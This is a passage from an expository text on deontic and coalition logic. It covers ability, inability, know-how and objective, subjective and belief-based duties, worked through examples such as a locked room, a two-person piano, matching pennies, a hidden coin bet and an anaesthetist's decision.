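3. Braking brings a car to a stop in time only if the car is moving fairly slowly. B's car was not, so B was not able to stop in state 1, and B's failure is a derived anomaly.
4. The duty to stop in state 1 becomes a duty to be driving fairly slowly, which B had in state 0.
5. Nothing in the report suggests that B could not have braked in state 0, so B was able to slow down. In state 1 B was still driving too fast, which is a basic anomaly.

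The system concludes that the accident happened because B did not slow down earlier. It does not treat B's position on the road as the cause, because the rule that drivers must keep to their own lane has an exception for overtaking.

The second rule could never apply if duty implied ability. In state 1 B would have no duty to stop, so there would be no duty to pass back to state 0. If Must and Able_To were duals, B's inability to stop would even create a duty not to stop. The system must allow B to have a duty that B cannot meet, as in the logics where Nora's duty persists.

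Because some accidents are nobody's fault, the system has a second kind of basic anomaly, a "disruptive factor", which includes an unpredictable obstacle other than a vehicle and an unpredictable event that makes a driver lose control. If an event was predictable, the driver had an earlier duty to meet whatever precondition would have made it possible to avoid the event's consequences.

The same distinction applies to the caretaker. If Nora had no reason to expect him to lock the door, his locking it is a disruptive factor and she is not at fault. If she knew that he locks up at the same time every day, she had a duty at eleven to leave or to tell him she was there. She was able to do either, so her failure to do so is a basic anomaly and her absence at noon is a derived one.

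Kayser and Nouioua analysed 60 reports by hand and wrote about 100 rules, which identify the cause that human readers find in those reports. They say this result is not yet meaningful, because they wrote the rules after reading the reports, and that they need to test the rules on new ones. Their account of ability is not entirely consistent. They say Able_To covers actions that fail for reasons the agent could not have known, but under their rules a technical fault makes an action unavailable whether or not the driver knows about the fault.

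## Adding other agents and incomplete knowledge

In the models so far, one agent chooses and the rest of the world determines which outcome follows. A colleague who may or may not ring Tom is treated like a coin toss, and the models do not record what Nora knows about her choices. Both simplifications leave out facts that affect duty. Two people who cannot move a piano separately may have a duty to move it together, and someone who has the right choice available may not know which one it is.

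### What a group can ensure

Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, introduced Coalition Logic for agents who act at the same time. If one agent can bring about one state and another agent can bring about a different state, a list of their separate powers doesn't settle what happens when both act. Pauly's models therefore attach a game to each state. Every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions fixes the next state. The main operator has this clause:

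- ⟨C⟩φ is true at a state if the members of group C have a joint action that makes φ true in the next state, whatever everyone else does.

For a group with one member, this is the same "some choice, every outcome" pattern as ABLE φ, except that φ concerns the next state. The brackets here always contain a set of agents, so ⟨{i}⟩φ expresses an ability, unlike the STIT formula ⟨i⟩φ, which means that i's choice does not rule out φ.

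Suppose Ann and Bill are standing at either end of a piano that takes two people to move:

| | Bill lifts | Bill stands by |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann lifts** | it moves | it stays |
| **Ann stands by** | it stays | it stays |

Neither Ann nor Bill can ensure alone that the piano moves, because the other may not lift. Together they can ensure it by both lifting. Wang uses a game of this form to show that two agents may together be able to reach a goal that neither can reach alone.

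This offers a way to answer the objection that the ability version of "ought implies can" denies Ann and Bill any duty to move the piano, because neither can guarantee that it moves. The pair can have the duty because the pair has the ability. Whether each person also has a duty to lift depends on the values of the outcomes. Suppose moving the piano is worth 10 and leaving it where it is is worth 0. If lifting alone does no harm, lifting is never worse than standing by and sometimes better, so Horty's dominance rule gives each of them a duty to lift. Now suppose that anyone who lifts alone hurts their back, and that this outcome is worth −5. For Ann, lifting is better if Bill lifts (10 against −5) and worse if he doesn't (−5 against 0). Neither choice dominates, so neither person has a duty to lift, although lifting together dominates everything else the pair could do.

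In words, the axioms of Coalition Logic are these:

- Every group can ensure a tautology.
- No group can ensure a contradiction.
- A group that can ensure φ can also ensure anything that follows from φ.
- If two groups have no member in common, and one can ensure φ and the other ψ, then together they can ensure both.
- If the empty group cannot ensure that φ is false, the group of everyone can ensure φ.

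The empty group has nothing to choose, so ⟨∅⟩φ means that φ will be true whatever anyone does.

Wang's list of axioms in *A Logic of Inability* leaves out the axiom about consequences. The other four do not imply it, since they allow a group that can ensure "φ and ψ" but cannot ensure φ. *Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) includes it among the conditions on the models.

Under the fourth axiom, superadditivity, two groups with no members in common can combine their abilities, because each can make its own choice. Nora was able to ring Tom and able to ring the caretaker, but not able to do both, because each ability needed a different choice from her. The axiom assumes that any combination of available actions can be carried out. If two people on either side of a narrow doorway can each step forward, there has to be an outcome in which both do so, and in that outcome at least one of them fails to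 get through. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) offers a weaker system for designers who doubt this assumption. Its axioms about groups are that a group able to bring about a result can also bring about its consequences, that larger groups can do whatever the smaller groups within them can, and that every available joint action has an outcome.

### An operator for inability

Wang's *A Logic of Inability* adds an operator to Coalition Logic for "group C is unable to ensure φ" and defines it as ¬⟨C⟩φ. The operator adds no expressive power, because its definition can replace it wherever it occurs. Wang also proves that the extended logic has no new theorems among formulas without the operator. The operator makes some laws easier to see and use, just as writing ◇φ instead of ¬□¬φ does.

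The operator means that for every joint action of C, the other agents have some response after which φ is false. It has no deontic content and, as Wang points out, does not mean that C is forbidden to bring about φ. Coalition Logic has no operator for duty, so the faulty inference from inability to prohibition can arise only after a designer adds MUST and a principle connecting it to ability.

Two of Wang's laws save a modeller work:

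- If a group is unable to ensure φ, so is every smaller group within it.
- If a group is unable to ensure φ, it is unable to ensure anything stronger than φ.

Five agents form 32 groups, counting the empty one. If a group of four cannot ensure φ, neither can any of the 15 smaller groups within it. Likewise, if Ann and Bill cannot move the piano at all, they cannot move it upstairs. Testing the largest group and the weakest goal is therefore the best way to establish a wide range of inabilities.

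Neither law holds in reverse. The pair may be able to move the piano even if Ann cannot move it alone, and they may be able to push it across the room even if they cannot get it upstairs.

Wang suggests using the operator in AI safety to state what a system cannot force, but warns that harm might still result from what the system and others do together.

### Matching pennies

Even if one side cannot bring something about, the other side may be unable to prevent it. For example, suppose Nora and Tom each put down a penny without seeing the other's. Nora wins if the pennies match, and Tom wins if they differ. Let p stand for "the pennies match".

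| | Tom plays heads | Tom plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora plays heads** | p | ¬p |
| **Nora plays tails** | ¬p | p |

Nora cannot ensure a match. If she plays heads, Tom may play tails, and if she plays tails, he may play heads. So ¬⟨{Nora}⟩p is true. But Tom cannot ensure that the pennies differ, because whichever side he plays, Nora may play the same one. So ⟨{Tom}⟩¬p is false, and this principle fails:

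¬⟨C⟩φ → ⟨everyone else⟩¬φ

For each of Nora's actions, Tom has a response that prevents a match, but the response depends on what she plays. To be sure of preventing one, he would need a single action that works against both heads and tails.

The principle would hold for Nora and Tom if Tom could see her penny before playing his own. His options would then be plans, such as "always heads", "copy her" and "do the opposite", and the last guarantees that the pennies differ. Pauly's Coalition Logic drops an assumption made in Rohit Parikh's earlier logic for two-player games, that games are determined. In a determined game, one side can always ensure φ or the other can ensure ¬φ.

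The reverse principle is valid. If Nora could ensure a match, Tom could not ensure that the pennies differ. Otherwise, by superadditivity, they could together ensure a contradiction.

Wang's *Beyond Ability* calls the position of each player here "full inability", since neither can ensure p or ensure ¬p. Together they have "full control", because they can agree on two heads or on a head and a tail. Being unable to ensure φ does not amount to full inability, because the agent may still be able to prevent φ. On a board that needs unanimity, for example, no single member can ensure that a motion passes, but each can block it.

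If one side has full control over φ, everyone else is fully unable with respect to it. The converse holds only in models that meet an extra condition, as determined games between two players do:

⟨C⟩φ ↔ ¬⟨everyone else⟩¬φ

In such models, the dual of one side's ability is an ability of the other side. This dual differs from the ones considered so far, but inability still does not amount to duty.

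### The group of everyone and the empty group

For two groups, exact dualities hold in every model. With N as the set of all agents, Wang proves:

¬⟨N⟩φ ↔ ⟨∅⟩¬φ

¬⟨∅⟩φ ↔ ⟨N⟩¬φ

⟨N⟩φ means that some combination of everybody's actions leads to φ, and ⟨∅⟩φ means that every combination does. These are ◇ and □ applied to the next state. If everybody together cannot bring something about, it is impossible. Matching pennies shows that this does not hold for smaller, nonempty groups, which may be unable to bring about something that can still happen.

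The dualities depend on treating chance as an agent. Suppose a woman draws a card from a shuffled pack and is the only agent. She cannot ensure a red card, but the card may still be red, so the first duality appears to fail. Coalition Logic excludes this model because the actions of all the agents must fix a single next state. The modeller must therefore add another agent, often called "nature", whose action determines the top card. "Everyone can ensure a red card" then means only that a red card is possible.

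The choice of agents also matters for the locked room. Let x be "Nora is out of the room", and suppose the caretaker is in the corridor and could turn the key back. Nora alone cannot ensure x, but she and the caretaker together can, so her leaving is not impossible. If the lock has jammed and nobody can open it, ⟨N⟩x is false and ⟨∅⟩¬x is true. In a logic with D3, which makes everything impossible forbidden, the jammed lock gives Nora a vacuous duty to stay in the room. No such duty follows if the caretaker could let her out.

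### Having the right choice without knowing which it is

Wang notes that the logic of inability doesn't distinguish between being unable to do something and not knowing that one can. The difference matters in an example Schwarz discusses, where Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know its combination, 448-961-5237. She can dial those digits, so under ABLE she is able to open the safe, just as under ABLE Kenny is able to spell "seize".

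Suppose that opening the safe would prevent a tragedy with no downside. In light of all the facts, Maisy may have a duty to dial 448-961-5237. But Schwarz thinks it wrong to say that she has a duty to open the safe, even though she knows that some sequence of digits would work, because she wouldn't know how to follow the advice. He gives the same reason in the case of Cyril and the digits of π. Schwarz rejects the reply that she does have the duty and is merely blameless for not fulfilling it, because he thinks this ignores the role of "ought" in giving advice.

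To represent the difference, a logic needs an operator for knowledge. Kφ, "the agent knows that φ", is true at a world if φ is true in every world that she cannot tell apart from it, including worlds in other moments. Take a simpler safe with three settings, one of which is right, and suppose that Maisy gets only one attempt:

| | She dials 1 | She dials 2 | She dials 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 is right** | opens | stays shut | stays shut |
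| **2 is right** | stays shut | opens | stays shut |
| **3 is right** | stays shut | stays shut | opens |

Each row is a moment and each cell is a world. Maisy knows which setting she dials but not which one is right, so she cannot tell apart the worlds in the same column. Let o be "the safe opens", and suppose that setting 1 is right.

- ABLE o is true, because the top row contains a choice that opens the safe.
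- K ABLE o is true, because every row contains one.
- ◇K o is false, because every column contains a world in which the safe stays shut.

So Maisy knows that some choice would work, but she doesn't know which one. If somebody tells her that 1 is right, the other two rows drop out and ◇K o becomes true. She gains this ability by learning a fact, without any new skill or opportunity.

◇Kφ asks for slightly more than Schwarz does. Dotty, who wrongly believes that the only door in the room is locked, can open it on his account. But she cannot rule out a moment in which it really is locked, so she has no choice of which she knows that it opens the door. His proviso, "if φ is under one's control", suggests a weaker formula:

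◇([i]φ ∧ K(ABLE φ → φ))

An agent is able to bring φ about if and only if she has a choice that guarantees φ and knows, in making it, that φ is true. On this definition, Dotty is able to open the door and Maisy is unable to open the safe. The definition also gives Schwarz's verdict on a variation with three doors, where only one is unlocked and trying a wrong door locks the right one. Dotty is then unable to get out, because she could do so only by luck.

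Both formulas cover a single choice, which is too narrow if the agent can find out what she needs to know. Suppose the combination is in an envelope on top of the safe. Nothing Maisy can dial now is something she knows will work, but she knows how to open the safe. Singh, in *Know-How*, allows for this with a definition that refers back to itself. An agent knows how to achieve φ if one of these conditions holds:

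- She already knows that φ is true.
- There is an action that she knows she can perform, and she knows that after performing it she will know how to achieve φ.

Maisy knows that she can open the envelope, and that she will then know which digits to dial. The definition also requires her to know when she has succeeded, since otherwise she might carry on and undo the result. Singh contrasts this with Brown's theory, in which the agent must have an action with the right outcomes but need not know of it.

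Know-how does not combine across groups the way ability does in Coalition Logic. *Distributed Knowing How* (2025) gives two reasons. Two groups' plans may take different numbers of steps, so the groups may not reach their goals at the same time. Even when each group needs only one step, it may be impossible to carry out both actions together.

### Objective and subjective duties

If ability can depend on knowledge, duty may have to as well. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) discusses three puzzles that Horty uses to show the problem. In one, somebody places a coin on a table and hides it from a gambler, who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. A correct bet wins €10, and anything else wins nothing.

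| | The coin shows heads | The coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet on heads** | 10 | 0 |
| **Bet on tails** | 0 | 10 |
| **Don't bet** | 0 | 0 |

The coin is already on the table, so each column is a moment of its own. Horty's dominance rule then leads to an odd result:

1. If the coin shows heads, betting on heads dominates the other choices, so the gambler has a duty to bet on heads and thereby to win.
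2. If it shows tails, she has a duty to bet on tails and thereby to win.
3. She has a duty to win in both moments that she cannot tell apart, so she knows that she has a duty to win.
4. Every choice wins nothing in at least one of the two moments, so she has no choice of which she knows that it wins.

The ability version of "ought implies can" holds because at each moment some choice guarantees a win. But knowing about this duty doesn't help the agent decide what to do.

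Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep this as the objective duty and add a subjective one, which compares choices across all the moments the agent cannot rule out. Betting on heads is better than betting on tails in one moment and worse in the other, so neither dominates the other. Because betting costs the gambler nothing, not betting is never better than either bet and is sometimes worse. She therefore has a subjective duty to bet, but no subjective duty to win. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list not betting among the best choices, although both bets dominate it by their own definition. This does not affect their conclusion that she has no subjective duty to win.

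The other two puzzles change only what she receives for not betting:

| Payment for not betting | Objective duty | Subjective duty |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | to bet correctly | to bet |
| €5 | to bet correctly | neither to bet nor to refrain |
| €10 | to end up with €10, by either route | not to bet |

The middle row has the same payoffs as the earlier case of the gambler who can keep $5 or stake it on a coin toss. That gambler had no duty to bet, because the coin could still land either way. Here the coin has already landed, so the objective duty is different, although neither gambler knows the outcome. The subjective duty is the same in both cases, which makes it the better guide to action.

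Each kind of duty has its own version of "ought implies can". If an agent has an objective duty that φ, then ABLE φ is true, and if she has a subjective duty that φ, then ◇Kφ is true. Neither kind of duty implies the other. Maisy has an objective duty to open the safe, but no subjective one.

Lacking the knowledge to do something does not create a subjective duty to avoid it. The gambler with the hidden coin cannot knowingly win, but she has no subjective duty not to win. The result for Nora is worse, because one axiom makes everything an agent knows to be settled a subjective duty. Once she knows that nobody can open the door in time, she has a subjective duty to be somewhere other than the station. D3 has the same effect, but here it is limited to what she knows.

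### Duties that depend on belief

Subjective duties treat all the possibilities an agent cannot rule out the same way, however unlikely some of them are. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2021) therefore adds a "doxastic" duty, which depends on how probable the agent thinks each possibility is. In its example, from the film *The Verdict*, an anaesthetist is preparing a patient for urgent surgery. The chart indicates that the patient's stomach is empty, although the patient ate an hour before admission. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies.

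In the model, anaesthetising a patient with an empty stomach has a value of 1, withholding the anaesthetic 0, and killing the patient −1. The anaesthetist thinks an empty stomach nine times as likely as a full one. The expected value of giving the anaesthetic is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

compared with 0 for withholding it.

| Kind of duty | How it compares choices | The anaesthetist's duty | What a duty that φ implies |
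|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | by their results in the actual moment | to withhold the anaesthetic | ABLE φ |
| Subjective | by their results in each moment she cannot rule out | none either way | ◇Kφ |
| Doxastic | by their expected value over those moments | to give the anaesthetic | ◇Kφ |

The last entry follows from the definition. An agent has a doxastic duty that φ only if, at every moment she cannot rule out, φ is true wherever she makes a choice with the highest expected value. If she made such a choice, φ would therefore be true in every world she could not tell apart from the actual one, so she would know that φ. The anaesthetist can knowingly give the anaesthetic, so she can have a doxastic duty to give it. She has no doxastic duty to give it safely, because she cannot knowingly do that.

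Ramírez Abarca and Broersen suggest that her false belief should in principle excuse her, since she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs. How far the model supports this depends on the numbers. If the patient's death had a value of −10, the expected value of giving the anaesthetic would be −0.1, and she would have a doxastic duty to withhold it. The model also takes her probabilities as given. An anaesthetist who was equally confident because she had not bothered to read the chart would have the same doxastic duty, so whether a false belief excuses someone also depends on how they came to hold it.
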